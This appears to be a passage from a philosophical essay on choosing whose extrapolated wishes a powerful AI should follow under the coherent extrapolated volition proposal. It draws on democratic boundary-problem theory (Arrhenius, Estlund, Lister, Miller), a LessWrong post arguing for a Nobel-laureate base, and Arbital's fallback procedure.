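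The charge of circularity covers three separate faults. First, agreement that was certain in advance is not evidence. Second, if a group has to authorize the choice of the base, someone must first choose that group, which leads to a regress. Third, a base's approval of its own boundary does not justify that boundary if rival bases would also approve of theirs.

A base can have any one of these faults without the other two. Suppose a designer picks people because they agree on ten questions, and they all think that the AI should have consulted everybody. Their agreement on those questions isn't evidence, because the designer arranged it, but they don't approve of the boundary drawn around them. If a designer instead picks a religious sect by lot, and its members believe that only members count, they were bound to approve of the boundary, but nobody arranged their agreement on how to treat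 malaria. A designer who includes all of humankind selects nobody for agreeing, but no vote authorized that choice. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Agreement that was certain in advance

An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Let $E$ be the observation that the chosen base agrees, and let the claim be that the base's answer is the better of two. Bayes' rule gives

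$$\frac{P(\text{better}\mid E)}{P(\text{worse}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid\text{better})}{P(E\mid\text{worse})}\times\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})}.$$

If the designer was certain to find a base that agrees, both probabilities of $E$ on the right-hand side are 1, and the odds do not change.

The designer does learn which answer the base favors, and that can be evidence that this answer is better. Suppose each of a hundred people independently has a 51 percent chance of favoring the better of two answers, and they split 60 to 40. Each supporter of the majority's answer multiplies the odds that it is better by $0.51/0.49$, and each opponent divides them by the same factor. Starting from even odds, the result is about 2.2 to 1. Someone who sees only the 60 and takes them for the whole population will put the odds at about 11 to 1.

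If the designer keeps the 40 instead, the same observer will put the odds at about 5 to 1 in favor of the answer that the full count makes less likely. All the evidence was in the full count, and leaving people out only hid some of it. (Real people's errors are not independent, so even the full count is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest.)

### Who decides who decides

Democratic theorists call this regress the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) asks who should vote on a settlement for Northern Ireland. A referendum in Northern Ireland or in the whole United Kingdom might well support keeping the existing border. An Irish nationalist would not be persuaded, because the disputed border defines the electorate. The nationalist and a unionist could disagree about this even if both were dedicated democrats.

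People could vote on who should vote, but somebody would have to decide who takes part in that vote, and so on without end. In a 1983 paper on the problem, quoted by Arrhenius, Frederick Whelan concluded that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution to disputes" over boundaries. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group must exist before anyone can use it. Whelan hoped that admitting this would moderate some of the claims people make for democracy as the only source of legitimate government.

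An extrapolation base has the same problem if its authority is supposed to come from agreement. A designer who asks the six whether they should be the base has already assumed an answer, and so has one who asks all ten. In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin describes the puzzle as one where the legitimate outcome of a decision is also its precondition. Rodin is replying to Arash Abizadeh, whose *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) proposes treating the people who rule in a democracy as unbounded in principle. For an extrapolation base, Abizadeh's proposal would suggest starting with everyone and demanding a reason for each exclusion.

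The regress might settle in practice, because each round of voting could give the same answer as the last, but that answer might depend on who votes first. Voters in the United Kingdom might always say that the United Kingdom should decide, while voters on the whole island of Ireland always say that the island should. Yudkowsky noticed similarly that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He was content with that as long as the result was a good place to live.

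A set of people is harder to accept as the starting point, because its members can vote to keep others out. This could happen even if the set starts with everyone. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that a coherent 80 percent of humanity would disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He declined to build in a rule against this, because the programmers would then be imposing their own judgment on humankind. At most, he would let someone inspect the outcome and switch the AI off.

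A reason that doesn't depend on any group's approval would end the regress. Arrhenius allows for such a reason by distinguishing democracy as a method from democracy as an ideal. Someone who values democracy only as a method for improving people's lives can choose whichever electorate would improve them most. If democracy is an ideal in its own right, Arrhenius thinks it already includes the principle that the people affected by a decision should take part in it. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen likewise argue in *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy* that we must say what makes democracy valuable before we can say who belongs.

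A designer would therefore have to say what agreement is for. If it is meant to find the right answer, the base should contain people who are unlikely to make the same mistakes as each other. If it is meant to prevent a fight over the AI, the base should contain the people who might fight. Neither purpose is a reason to choose people because they already agree.

Choosing "the wise" doesn't avoid the problem. When someone suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare group might have a better vision than most people, he asked how the AI would know what is wiser without first consulting somebody's judgment of wisdom. He said you can't ask what definition of the made-up word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. The extrapolation has to start with something other than wisdom, such as knowing more or thinking faster.

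Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who wrote *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, instead let each people define itself. Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Schumpeter* (2020) quotes his acceptance of "disqualifications on grounds of economic status, religion and sex", and his remark that a race-conscious nation may link fitness to race. Elliott (1994), in *Joseph A. Schumpeter and the Theory of Democracy*, notes that on this view the group participating in public life could in theory be very narrow. On Schumpeter's view, the law that moved Tuskegee's Black voters outside the city would not by itself have made Alabama undemocratic.

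Schumpeter's view is more defensible as a description than as a justification. According to Elliott, Schumpeter didn't regard democracy as an end in itself, so calling a country democratic didn't imply that its boundary was just. A designer who borrows his answer gets a definition of the base but no reason for outsiders to accept its decisions. A nation can also define itself through its customs and institutions, whereas a base doesn't exist until the designer picks it, so a base that "defines itself" does so through members the designer chose.

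### Groups that accept only their own authority

Political liberals hold that a state may coerce people only on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept despite their different religions and philosophies. John Rawls, the best known of them, wanted to apply this requirement without claiming that the grounds were true. Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, defends the requirement but argues that it must rely on some claim to truth.

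Estlund states the rule in a general form. Let $C$ be some group of citizens. Nobody may use a doctrine as a premise in justifying political power unless every member of $C$ could accept it. People outside $C$ don't have to accept it. "Doctrine" covers facts, principles and practical proposals, so the rule is itself a doctrine. Political liberals use it in justifying political power, so it has to pass its own test. Estlund sees no reason to exempt it, because the moral reasons for applying the rule to other doctrines apply here too. He calls a version with such an exemption dogmatic.

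Failing the test would not make the rule false, but it would bar anyone from using it. Estlund compares this to the theory that judges should interpret the US Constitution only by doctrines found in the original document. If the document doesn't contain that theory, judges who follow the theory can't use it. The theory would have passed the test if the drafters had written it in.

Suppose $C$ is the set of all redheads. Every redhead then has a veto and nobody else does. Many redheads would find this as silly as other people would, so they would reject the rule and it would fail its own test. To pass, $C$ must be a group in which each member accepts that all the members, and only the members, have a veto. Estlund calls such a group insular.

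The group has to be insular even if its members are idealized. This holds whether "reasonable people" means actual people when they are being reasonable or imaginary people who always are. It also holds for people whose volitions an AI has extrapolated.

Many groups could be insular. Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect many of whose members died in a confrontation with federal authorities in Waco, Texas, in 1993. He supposes that each member recognizes the objections of all Branch Davidians and of nobody else. They would then meet the condition as well as any group of reasonable citizens could. The state cannot give vetoes to both groups, because each denies the other's. Political liberals cannot settle the matter by saying that reasonable citizens accept their own authority, because the Branch Davidians accept theirs too. If political liberals may never appeal to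 truth, they have no way to choose.

Estlund concludes that political liberals must claim truth for one doctrine, the one that says whose acceptance counts. The members of that group must accept this doctrine, and it must also be true, while every other doctrine needs only to be acceptable to them. An approximate truth is enough for Estlund, and he uses "true" in a minimal sense, in which calling a statement true is just asserting it.

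One of his examples is a finding by the US Food and Drug Administration that smoking causes cancer. An official who doesn't believe the finding can still use it to justify a regulation if a correct higher rule makes the agency's findings a proper basis for policy. But that higher rule can't get all of its authority from itself.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that anyone proposing a theory of justice must present it as true and as part of a full account of morality. Estlund replies that people can have a duty to follow rules that aren't the true ones. For example, students might have to obey a teacher's imperfect moral rules if no other rules were acceptable to every reasonable student. So a designer who follows Estlund must claim only that the people in the base are the right ones to ask, not that their wishes are morally right.

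### Estlund's argument applied to a base

Estlund's argument is easier to follow with the ten people who split six to four:

1. The designer's rule is that the AI may act on what every member of the base would want, and that nobody else's objection counts.
2. The choice of base affects what the AI does, so the members' extrapolated volitions must accept that choice as well.
3. If the six are the base, each of them must think that the six, and only the six, have a veto. If even one would want to consult the four, the base fails its own test.
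4. If the six do all think this way, the four may equally all think that only the four count.
5. The AI can't act for both groups, because they want opposite things.
6. The designer therefore needs a reason for preferring one of them that would be a good reason whether or not its members accepted it.

Yudkowsky's proposal requires coherence rather than unanimity, which makes it easier for a base to approve of itself. If 90 percent approval is enough, a base of 60 people can keep its boundary even if six of them would rather have included everyone. More groups can therefore pass, which makes step 6 more pressing.

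Humankind as a whole would probably fail the unanimous version of the self-approval test, because some people, under extrapolation, might want animals to count too, and others might want only fellow believers to count. An insular sect would pass, so a designer who treated self-approval as a qualification would have a reason to prefer the sect to humankind. That seems a good reason not to treat self-approval as a qualification.

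Estlund admits that his truth requirement may comfort the Branch Davidian as much as anyone else, since each side can declare the other's criterion false. He answers that the two claims are not equally good, because at most one of the criteria can be true. That is right, but a designer still has to work out which criterion is true, if either is, and can't do so by asking either group.

Yudkowsky offers one way of deciding whom to include. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear ruining the future, asks what advice he would give them, and resolves to follow it himself. He thinks they would advise him to include the whole world, because they couldn't expect him to include only Muslims. In effect, the test removes the names from a proposed boundary, so "count only us" becomes "count only your own group", which gives every insular group an equal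 claim. A sect could get around this with a general description, such as "those who have studied the true scripture". Believers who think God singled them out may also see no reason to remove the names. Still, the test provides an argument about the boundary without first consulting the people already inside it.

### Counting only reasonable people

Political liberals such as Jonathan Quong reply that they owe a justification only to reasonable citizens, so a sect's rejection of it is no objection. There is a good motive for limiting whose acceptance matters. Lister (2010) explains in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that if everyone's actual acceptance were necessary, crazy and vicious people could defeat plainly sound principles.

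Raz objected that political decisions affect unreasonable people's lives as much as anyone's, so if other people's agreement is necessary, theirs should be too. Lister answers that unreasonable people keep their vote and their freedom of speech. Other citizens disregard their unreasonable objections only when deciding how to vote, and he doubts that this is unequal treatment. But people whom a designer leaves out of an extrapolation base have no vote in the extrapolation, so Lister's answer is much weaker in their case.

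Even if limiting the audience is fair, reasonable people must still form an insular group, one whose members all recognize one another, and nobody else, as reasonable. Lister doubts that they can. Suppose everyone's view falls on a line from 0 to 100, and each person regards as reasonable any view within 20 points of their own. In a group that runs from 40 to 60, all the members recognize one another. But the person at 40 also recognizes views down to 20, and the person at 60 recognizes views up to 80, so they would give vetoes to outsiders. In a wider group, from 30 to 70, the people at the two ends don't recognize each other.

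For the group from 40 to 60 to be insular, the person at 40 would have to accept a view 20 points away on one side and reject a view one point away on the other, which Lister finds implausible. But if the population had gaps, so that the nearest outsiders were at 10 and 90, the members would recognize only one another. Insular groups are therefore most likely where people have already split into separate camps.

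Lister discusses two replies that Quong suggested. One is that being reasonable might be a status that a person either has or lacks, in which case there is no spectrum. Lister answers that the traits behind it come in degrees, and that a person can have too much of some of them. For example, someone who takes a moral monster's point of view too seriously is too willing to see other sides.

Quong's other reply separates the rule from the list of people who satisfy it. All redheads might agree that redheads count while disagreeing about whether Andrew is one. This works for hair because having redder hair probably doesn't make people stricter about what counts as red. But barely reasonable people are likely to have a different idea of reasonableness from fully reasonable people. A designer would also eventually have to apply the rule to real people, which requires a list.

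Estlund later proposed a simpler solution. He added a condition that people must accept the correct account of who is qualified in order to be qualified themselves, so anyone who rejects that account is not qualified. He pointed out that political liberals already require certain beliefs, such as that people are free and equal.

Lister objects that these two requirements differ. If a designer admits only people who believe in equality, they may or may not accept the boundary, as with the redheads. If the designer admits only people who accept the boundary, the members accept it by definition, so the designer could draw any boundary and report that everyone inside approves. Estlund can answer that the boundary must still be true, but then its truth alone justifies it and the members' acceptance adds nothing. Lister concludes that this part of the rule no longer has to pass its own test, which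 makes it dogmatic in Estlund's sense.

### Disagreement about the default

A rule that requires agreement also needs a default for when people don't agree. The obvious default for an AI is to do nothing, but people can disagree about what that means. Suppose an AI has suppressed a disease for years and the base no longer agrees that it should. Doing nothing could mean ending the treatment, so that the AI stops acting, or continuing it, so that the world stays as it is.

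The choice of default can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 people want the AI to continue and 40 want it to stop, and opposition counts double, as in the earlier model of Yudkowsky's rule. If stopping is the default, the proposal to continue scores $60 - 80 = -20$, as before, and the AI stops. If continuing is the default, the proposal to stop scores $40 - 120 = -80$, and the AI continues. Under simple majority rule, the AI would continue in both cases.

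Lister shows that governments have this difficulty too. Suppose a state that bans assault in public adds a ban on assault at home. It now does more, because it punishes people who beat their spouses, but also less, because it no longer treats someone who defends a beaten spouse as an attacker. People can also disagree about which choices to bundle together. Someone might reasonably reject redistributive taxes on their own, yet prefer property law combined with such taxes to no property law at all.

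If the rule has to pass its own test, the members must accept its default as well as its boundary. Lister says that the rule must then be insular in two dimensions. A designer might respond by selecting people for their views on both. If 60 percent of people share the preferred view of the boundary, and 60 percent of those share the preferred view of the default, only 36 percent remain. A rule meant to respect most people's convictions could therefore exclude most people from its base.

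Lister also considers ways to exempt the rule from its own test. One is to require that people accept what a government does, but not the same reasons for it. A designer could similarly say that only the AI's actions need agreement, not the choice of base. This avoids the trouble with insularity, but the designer must then defend the choice of base as correct, which Estlund's argument also requires.

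Another possible solution is to require less agreement. Quong distinguishes disagreements about basic values from disagreements about what follows from shared values, and argues that political liberals need only avoid relying on claims that are disputed in the first way. On this standard, a designer could defend a boundary by appealing to a shared premise, such as the premise that everyone's life matters, even if reasonable people drew different boundaries from it. Lister thinks a weaker requirement like this is the most plausible solution. But several boundaries could meet it, so the designer would still need a reason for choosing among them.

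### When agreement is only part of the reason

All three faults are most serious when agreement is the only criterion for choosing a base. They matter less when agreement is one of several criteria, and even less when it is used only to break ties.

| Role of agreement | Loss of evidence | Regress | Self-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only criterion | Complete on the questions used to choose the base, if some group was certain to agree | Remains, because someone must choose among the groups that agree | Any insular group can claim it |
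| One of several | Partial, if the search could have failed | Stops if the other criteria have independent reasons | Still can't decide between groups that meet the other criteria |
| Tie-breaker | Usually small | Agreement adds none | Not needed to justify the base |

When agreement is one of several criteria for choosing a base, its significance depends on how easily the designer could have failed to find a base that meets them all. Suppose the base must be unanimous and contain more than half of all adults. On a single yes-or-no question, one side will almost always have more than half, so finding such a base means little. On ten questions, there may be no majority that agrees on all ten. If there is one, people's answers are more alike than they had to be, though the designer could have learned that by counting everyone's answers.

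The other criteria must also leave few groups to choose from. If a thousand groups are large and well informed, and the designer picks the one whose members agree most, agreement has still determined what the AI will do. The designer can justify choosing a large, informed group over a small, ignorant one, but not choosing this group over the other 999.

If two bases have equally good claims, the designer could choose between them by tossing a coin. Choosing the one with more agreement instead inflates the result a little. If each base independently has an even chance of reaching some level of agreement, the better of the two will reach it three times out of four. When the bases want opposite things, this method is also less fair than a coin, because the choice of base decides which side wins, and a designer who knows which group agrees more knows the winner in advance.

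Ties are more common when the designer compares the claims coarsely. A designer who scores them from 0 to 100 will seldom find two bases tied, but one who sorts them only into acceptable and unacceptable may find thousands tied, and will then choose among them mainly by agreement.

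## Reasons for a selective base and the replies to them

A designer may also want a small base for reasons other than agreement, such as cost or the members' good character. Perhaps the fullest case for one is *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 post by a writer using the name Phlebas on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Phlebas accepts Yudkowsky's method of extrapolation and disputes only whose volitions should go into it. The post argues that using one person would be too risky, because that person might be a psychopath, but that a fairly small group of distinguished people might be better than all of humankind. Its main example is the winners of Nobel Prizes other than the Peace Prize.

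One argument for choosing laureates is that they come readily to mind, so the choice would seem less arbitrary than choosing the programmers. Phlebas admits that all of humankind is an even more obvious choice. A commenter added that if everyone had to guess whom other people would name as humankind's moral spokesman, the Pope would probably win. The obviousness of a choice is therefore little evidence that it is good, and the case for laureates depends on the other arguments.

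### Modelling billions of people

Even after someone learns to scan one brain in detail, scanning seven billion might be impossibly expensive. Some people would refuse, and forcing them would cause political turmoil. If the AI then found nothing coherent and shut itself down, the expense and turmoil would have achieved nothing, and Phlebas expects few people would support a second attempt. A failed attempt with laureates would waste only money and some of their time.

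This argument does not separate the choice of whose brains to scan from the choice of whose wishes to count. An AI could study some people closely to estimate what everyone would want, as a pollster questions a thousand people to learn what a whole country thinks. Yudkowsky allowed for such estimates. He thought it might be good enough if an approximate model gave a 99 percent probability that a perfect model would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on some proposal.

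Commenters on Phlebas's post suggested choosing the base by lottery. Three hundred random people would be no harder to model than three hundred laureates, and their support for a proposal would usually be within about six percentage points of humankind's. Their mean pairwise agreement would on average equal humankind's, because a fair draw gives every pair of people the same chance of inclusion. A lottery therefore makes the base smaller but not more coherent. It can, however, miss small minorities. If a group makes up one in a thousand people, a draw of 300 will miss it about three times out of four, though a draw of 5,000 will miss it less than one time in a hundred.

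Phlebas replied that the organizers would still have to count everyone and get them to comply, and suggested drawing only from people who apply. That would limit the base to people willing to let a machine read their brains, who may have unusual views about machines. Another suggestion was to mix distinguished people with randomly chosen ones. Feasibility is a reason to study fewer people, but not a reason to choose laureates over any other few hundred.

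### A clearer signal

Yudkowsky's proposal can fail if people's extrapolated wishes contradict themselves, which he calls muddle, or are too hard to predict, which he calls spread. Phlebas argues that a select group would have less of both, because its members "are likely to be (or can be chosen to be) a relatively homogeneous group". In the parentheses, Phlebas openly proposes choosing members who agree. If the laureates turned out to disagree, a designer following this advice could choose another group, or keep only the laureates who agreed.

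Choosing similar people removes conflicts between them, but it might not reduce muddle or spread, because a single person can be inconsistent or unpredictable. Someone who wants a banana only when he doesn't have one is muddled, however many people share his tastes.

Yudkowsky accepts that the AI might find nothing that humankind can be said to want. Designers could try a few reasonable definitions of "want", but they shouldn't get a coherent answer by answering a different question, such as what three hundred laureates want.

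Phlebas has a better argument about time. A harder design takes longer to build, and meanwhile someone less careful might build a dangerous AI. How much time a homogeneous base would save depends on how much agreement the AI needs. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online reference article about the proposal, supposes that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but that people would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If the urgent task is to prevent disasters that almost nobody wants, all of humankind may agree enough to guide the AI, and it can leave disputed questions for later.

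In the comments, Phlebas added that programmers could get to know a small group of minds in detail and run trials on them. They could do that and still apply the finished method to everyone, just as drug companies test a drug on a few thousand people before selling it to millions.

Phlebas also suggests that extrapolating a few people well might reflect humankind's wishes better than extrapolating everyone badly. This is possible, but a designer with this aim should look for people whose wishes together best predict everyone else's, and such a group would probably be varied.

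### Better values

Phlebas expects laureates to be more civilized than most people and more likely to be kind once an AI has extrapolated their values. If the base included everyone, the refined values of a few might get lost among cruder ones, and the AI might steer humankind towards an ignoble future of mere pleasure. Phlebas also sees starting with refined people as insurance in case the programmers do the extrapolation badly, though learning and reflection might well bring anyone to the same values as a laureate.

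Several commenters doubted that laureates were the right people to choose. One pointed out that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which the extrapolation already supplies, and saw no reason to think that great scientists have better characters. Another worried about relying on people with similar backgrounds and "unusually large egos".

Yudkowsky answered a similar suggestion in 2004 by asking, "What if our best are not good enough?" The AI would then have to extrapolate them further, and if it can do that, it might as well extrapolate everyone. This is a good answer if extrapolation works well, but the insurance argument is about what happens if it doesn't. In that case the laureates would keep more of their faults too, and Phlebas admits that they might all fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

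The insurance is weaker the more alike the members are. Phlebas relies on the law of large numbers to make a group safer than one person, but averaging removes only the faults that people don't share. If faults have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of $n$ members, the group averages them out only as well as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

independent people would. With 300 members and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five people. The homogeneity that gives a clear signal therefore also makes shared mistakes more likely to survive. All of humankind shares some faults as well, but presumably fewer than a group chosen for similarity.

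Yudkowsky also objects to letting programmers define wisdom and kindness and then search for people who have them. He calls this "taking over the world by proxy", because programmers who choose whose values to extrapolate can determine the outcome even if they leave out their own. Using Nobel Prizes makes their influence less direct, since prize committees choose the laureates. But the programmers would still choose which prizes count, and leaving out the Peace Prize is one such choice.

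One commenter feared that a selected group's wishes would harm the people left out. That harm would be less likely if the AI could reliably pick out the members' most altruistic wishes, but then there would be less need for a narrow group. Phlebas replied that including everyone protects small groups only if the AI is so sensitive to individual objections that it does almost nothing. But the earlier model, where each opponent counts as much as $w$ supporters, can protect sizable minorities without giving every individual a veto. Opponents can block a proposal once they make up $1/(1+w)$ of the base, which is a third with $w = 2$ and a sixth with $w = 5$.

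### Fairness and the stakes

Phlebas argues that the designer should choose whichever base is likely to produce the best future, because disenfranchisement is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the joy and suffering at stake. Phlebas adds that the base's members could always let everyone else in later.

High stakes increase both the benefit of choosing the right group and the harm of choosing the wrong one. Yudkowsky makes this point with a test in which he follows the advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers. In his story, these programmers run the same test in reverse and ask what they would advise an atheistic American Jew building a superintelligence. One suggests telling him to follow the Qur'an, but another objects that he would never do so. They need advice that would help someone escape mistakes he doesn't know he is making. To persuade him to take it, they would have to point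 out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

Phlebas is not persuaded by this, holding that Al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humankind and the laureates would be better, and is "quite happy" to rely on personal judgment in saying so. That judgment may be correct, but other teams could be just as sure that different groups were best, and at most one team could be right. A team's confidence is therefore weak evidence that its choice is best, though the team might also have reasons it could show the others.

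A commenter compared choosing one's favorite group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but both are worse off if both do. Suppose two teams are equally likely to finish first. Each values a future based on its own group at 10, one based on everyone at 8, and one based on the rival's group at 0. A team can then expect the following average value.

| | Rival would include everyone | Rival would include only its own group |
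|---|---|---|
| Team would include everyone | 8 | 4 |
| Team would include only its own group | 9 | 5 |

A team gains a point by planning to use its own group, whatever the rival does, but if both teams do so, each expects 5 instead of 8. Both would do better with a binding agreement to include everyone. The dilemma disappears if the groups want similar things. For example, if each team values the use of the rival's group at 7, each expects 8.5 when both are selective, which is more than the 8 from including everyone.

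Phlebas accepted this as a point in favor of including everyone, if other teams were likely to be at a similar stage. The commenter listed five projects working towards general AI in 2011, and there are many more now.

Self-interest can lead to a different selective base. Another commenter on the post began by wanting an AI to follow only the commenter's own volition, then realized that other people would try to prevent this unless it followed theirs too, which leads to a base of everyone who could have stopped the project. Similarly, a commenter on Arbital's article argues that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, which seems an odd way to avoid conflict with them. This is a serious argument if the purpose is peace, but it selects people for their power and so gives little weight to children or the poor.

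### When most people are selfish

The argument from better values would be hardest to dismiss if most people remained callous after any amount of learning and reflection. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem and describes a case where 90 percent of people would want a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. They would want this so much that the other 10 percent, including the AI's sponsors, couldn't stop them even under a rule that gives extra influence to strong objections.

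The usual reasons for including everyone then become much weaker. Fairness to the 90 percent conflicts with fairness to the artificial people. The sponsors don't need the majority's support, because in this scenario they never had it. They also can't regard the majority's extrapolated wishes as wiser than their own, since even their own extrapolated selves would reject those wishes.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar case in 2004, with 20 percent of people kind and the rest willing to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture minds. If the programmers switched the AI off, he would let them try extrapolating something else, such as an imaginary civilization of kind people. Arbital proposes a more definite procedure:

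1. The AI works out the coherent extrapolated volition of everyone alive.
2. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and their combined volition votes yes or no on the first result. If the vote is yes, the AI acts on everyone's volition.
3. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but drops the parts of their volitions that would disregard other people if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down.

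The contributors can't amend a result. They are supposed to judge only whether it is too horrible to allow, and the AI has to ignore any strategic reasons they might have, such as voting no in the hope of getting the fallback. Similarly, when the AI extrapolates everyone's values, it removes any worry about the coming check, so that the prospect of a veto doesn't change what people want.

These limits give the contributors much less power than a designer who chooses the whole base would have. However, much depends on who counts as a contributor and how much weight each one has. Arbital suggests weighting people by some mix of what they did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. A billionaire who gives ten million dollars would have a large weight by the first standard and a small one by the last. If the contributors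 are callous, the check fails, because nobody filters their volitions before they vote.

A few malicious people could be dangerous too, if the rules give them enough bargaining power. In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this problem in a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which people bargain over decisions and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that heaven is worth 1 and hell −100. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the expected value of failing to agree is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$. The other 99 percent would therefore give up almost everything to reach an agreement. Yudkowsky concludes that bargaining should not start from a random dictator, so in this case he would change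 the bargaining rule rather than the base.

### Exclusion for disagreement or for conduct

The fallback's rule does not mention agreement, though it could be another form of selection by agreement because it leaves out parts of people's volitions. The rule keeps people who would still consider others when they had the power to ignore them, even if they oppose the majority on every question, and at least partly leaves out those who would not, including any who agree with the majority about everything.

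The fallback can also lower agreement. Suppose the rule entirely drops 90 callous people from a group of a hundred. On a question where the 90 all favor one answer and the other ten are evenly split, dropping the 90 lowers mean pairwise agreement from 0.90 to 0.44, so a designer who wanted a coherent base would have kept them.

Still, the rule concerns what people would do in a position that hardly anyone has ever held, so the AI has to predict their conduct from their values. The rule's wording also affects how much disagreement leads to exclusion. Arbital's short version excludes whatever would act unilaterally "and without any concern for others". The longer version excludes volitions that would not extrapolate other people's wishes "or care about their welfare". One could read this as excluding anyone who fails on either count. A kindly ruler who cared about people's welfare but didn't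 believe in extrapolation would then be out, and so might someone who wanted to extrapolate only Nobel laureates for everyone's benefit. On that reading, the longer version, unlike the short one, partly requires people to accept the designer's method, which resembles making acceptance of the boundary a condition of membership.

The contributors' vote is a bigger problem. The designers state the rule in advance, but the AI applies it only if the contributors reject what everyone wants. Although the rule is about conduct, the same callous person could therefore be in or out of the base depending on whether the contributors dislike the overall result. A designer could remove this dependence by applying the rule from the start, but this would exclude some people even when including them would have done no harm.

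Arbital defends the rule by arguing that nobody it excludes can consistently complain. If acting unilaterally is acceptable, others may unilaterally exclude them, and if it isn't, they have failed by their own standard. The argument works only if the AI predicts their conduct correctly.

### Communities that already exist

Political philosophy offers a better reason for a limited base than the supposed virtue of prizewinners. Miller (2020) argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that boundaries should enclose people who can govern themselves as equals and feel solidarity with one another. Equality requires a stable group that makes many decisions together, so that people who lose one vote can expect to win others. It also requires the members' interests to be interconnected, because otherwise the same majority might win every time. Solidarity makes people more willing to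 obey laws they dislike and less willing to impose policies that divide the group.

Shared identity may help to create this solidarity. Miller describes a debate over whether any group can develop enough solidarity by cooperating over time, or whether it needs something in common beforehand, such as a culture. He doesn't settle the debate, but thinks that the more people expect of a democracy, the more they will look for a prior bond. McBride, in *Identity, Unity, and the Limits of Democracy*, uses Northern Ireland to argue that a self-governing people need not be an ethnic group.

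Solidarity is valuable largely because it helps people who disagree live together. Miller's argument could therefore support choosing as the base a town whose people quarrel but trust one another.

Only part of the argument applies to extrapolation, though. The members of a base don't have to obey laws or accept losing a vote, because the AI decides. But if they care about one another, their extrapolated volitions may include a wish for outcomes that everyone can accept. This goodwill may not extend to people outside the community.

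Miller also thinks that a group should ideally decide only for the area where its members alone live, and only on issues that are properly theirs. This condition suits a town whose AI runs its buses and schools. If the AI's decisions affect the whole world, no single town or country meets the condition, however much solidarity it has. The designer would then have to limit what the AI does or include more people.

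People affected by a body's decisions don't always have a right to join it. Miller's example is job applicants, who have a great deal at stake but are entitled only to fair consideration, not to a seat on the selection committee. He thinks the case for including people is stronger when they are subject to enforceable rules that shape their lives, because those rules can threaten their autonomy. People living under a very powerful AI would be more like the subjects of a government than like job applicants.

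Miller would sometimes divide an existing country, for example when a cultural majority always outvotes a minority. Each group then has its own government, although the division may look like choosing people because they agree. By contrast, a designer who keeps only one camp in the base leaves the other with nothing.

A community that turns out to agree also differs from one that a designer assembled to agree. Suppose a designer commits to using an island's register of 1,000 residents, then finds that 900 of them want the same thing. They might have disagreed, so the designer learns something about them, though perhaps only that they had the same schooling. If the designer instead gathers 900 people with that wish and 100 without it from around the world, the designer learns nothing new from the 90 percent agreement. The islanders would also still be neighbors if they changed their minds,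 whereas the assembled group would lose its only reason for being together.

A group defined by an old boundary can still have been selected for agreement. The islanders' ancestors may have expelled dissenters, or people may have moved to the island because they shared the residents' religion. Searching hundreds of islands for the one whose residents agree most would also be selection by agreement.

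### If the group disagreed

A designer can test any reason for preferring a particular group by asking whether it would still apply to the same people if they disagreed with each other. The test should change only the members' opinions and keep fixed whatever property the reason relies on, such as living in the same town. A designer who would respond to a split among "the wise" by deciding that half of them weren't wise after all was choosing them at least partly for their opinions.

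| Reason for the base | Would it still pick this group? |
|---|---|
| Modelling fewer people is cheaper | Yes, but it would pick any other group of the same size just as readily. |
| A homogeneous group gives a clearer signal | No. The group would no longer be homogeneous. |
| The members have better values | Only if the designer can recognize good values without checking for particular opinions. |
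| The members could start a conflict over the AI | Yes, and disagreement makes including them more important. |
| The members would consider others if they had power | Yes, if the test doesn't require them to accept the designer's method. |
| The members belong to a community with solidarity | Yes, as long as their solidarity survives the disagreement. |

The table omits the argument that fairness matters little compared with the stakes, because that argument doesn't favor any group and only removes an objection to leaving people out. A "yes" in the table doesn't make a reason good enough, since a designer who chose the best-armed people in the world could also truthfully say that those people's opinions played no part in the choice.

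## What those left out can object

People left out of a base, the group whose wishes the AI combines, have little to complain about if the AI never affects them. How much they can object to depends on whose lives the AI's actions change, so judging a base requires comparing the people in it with the people the AI affects.

### Sixty people in a valley of a hundred

Suppose a hundred people live in a valley, sixty upstream and forty downstream. The sixty upstream want an AI to act on their extrapolated volitions, which agree.

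If the AI runs only the sixty's own houses and fields, their consent is nearly enough. They must also have a fair claim to the land and materials the AI uses, and any member who stops consenting must be able to leave. The forty may think the sixty live badly, but they would need to explain why that entitles them to object.

The AI might also dam the river to water the sixty's fields, leaving the forty with a dry riverbed every August. The sixty's agreement can't justify that, because the people who lose the water never agreed. The sixty could let enough water through, pay for the loss, or give the forty a say in decisions about the river. They still wouldn't have to consult the forty about matters that affect only themselves.

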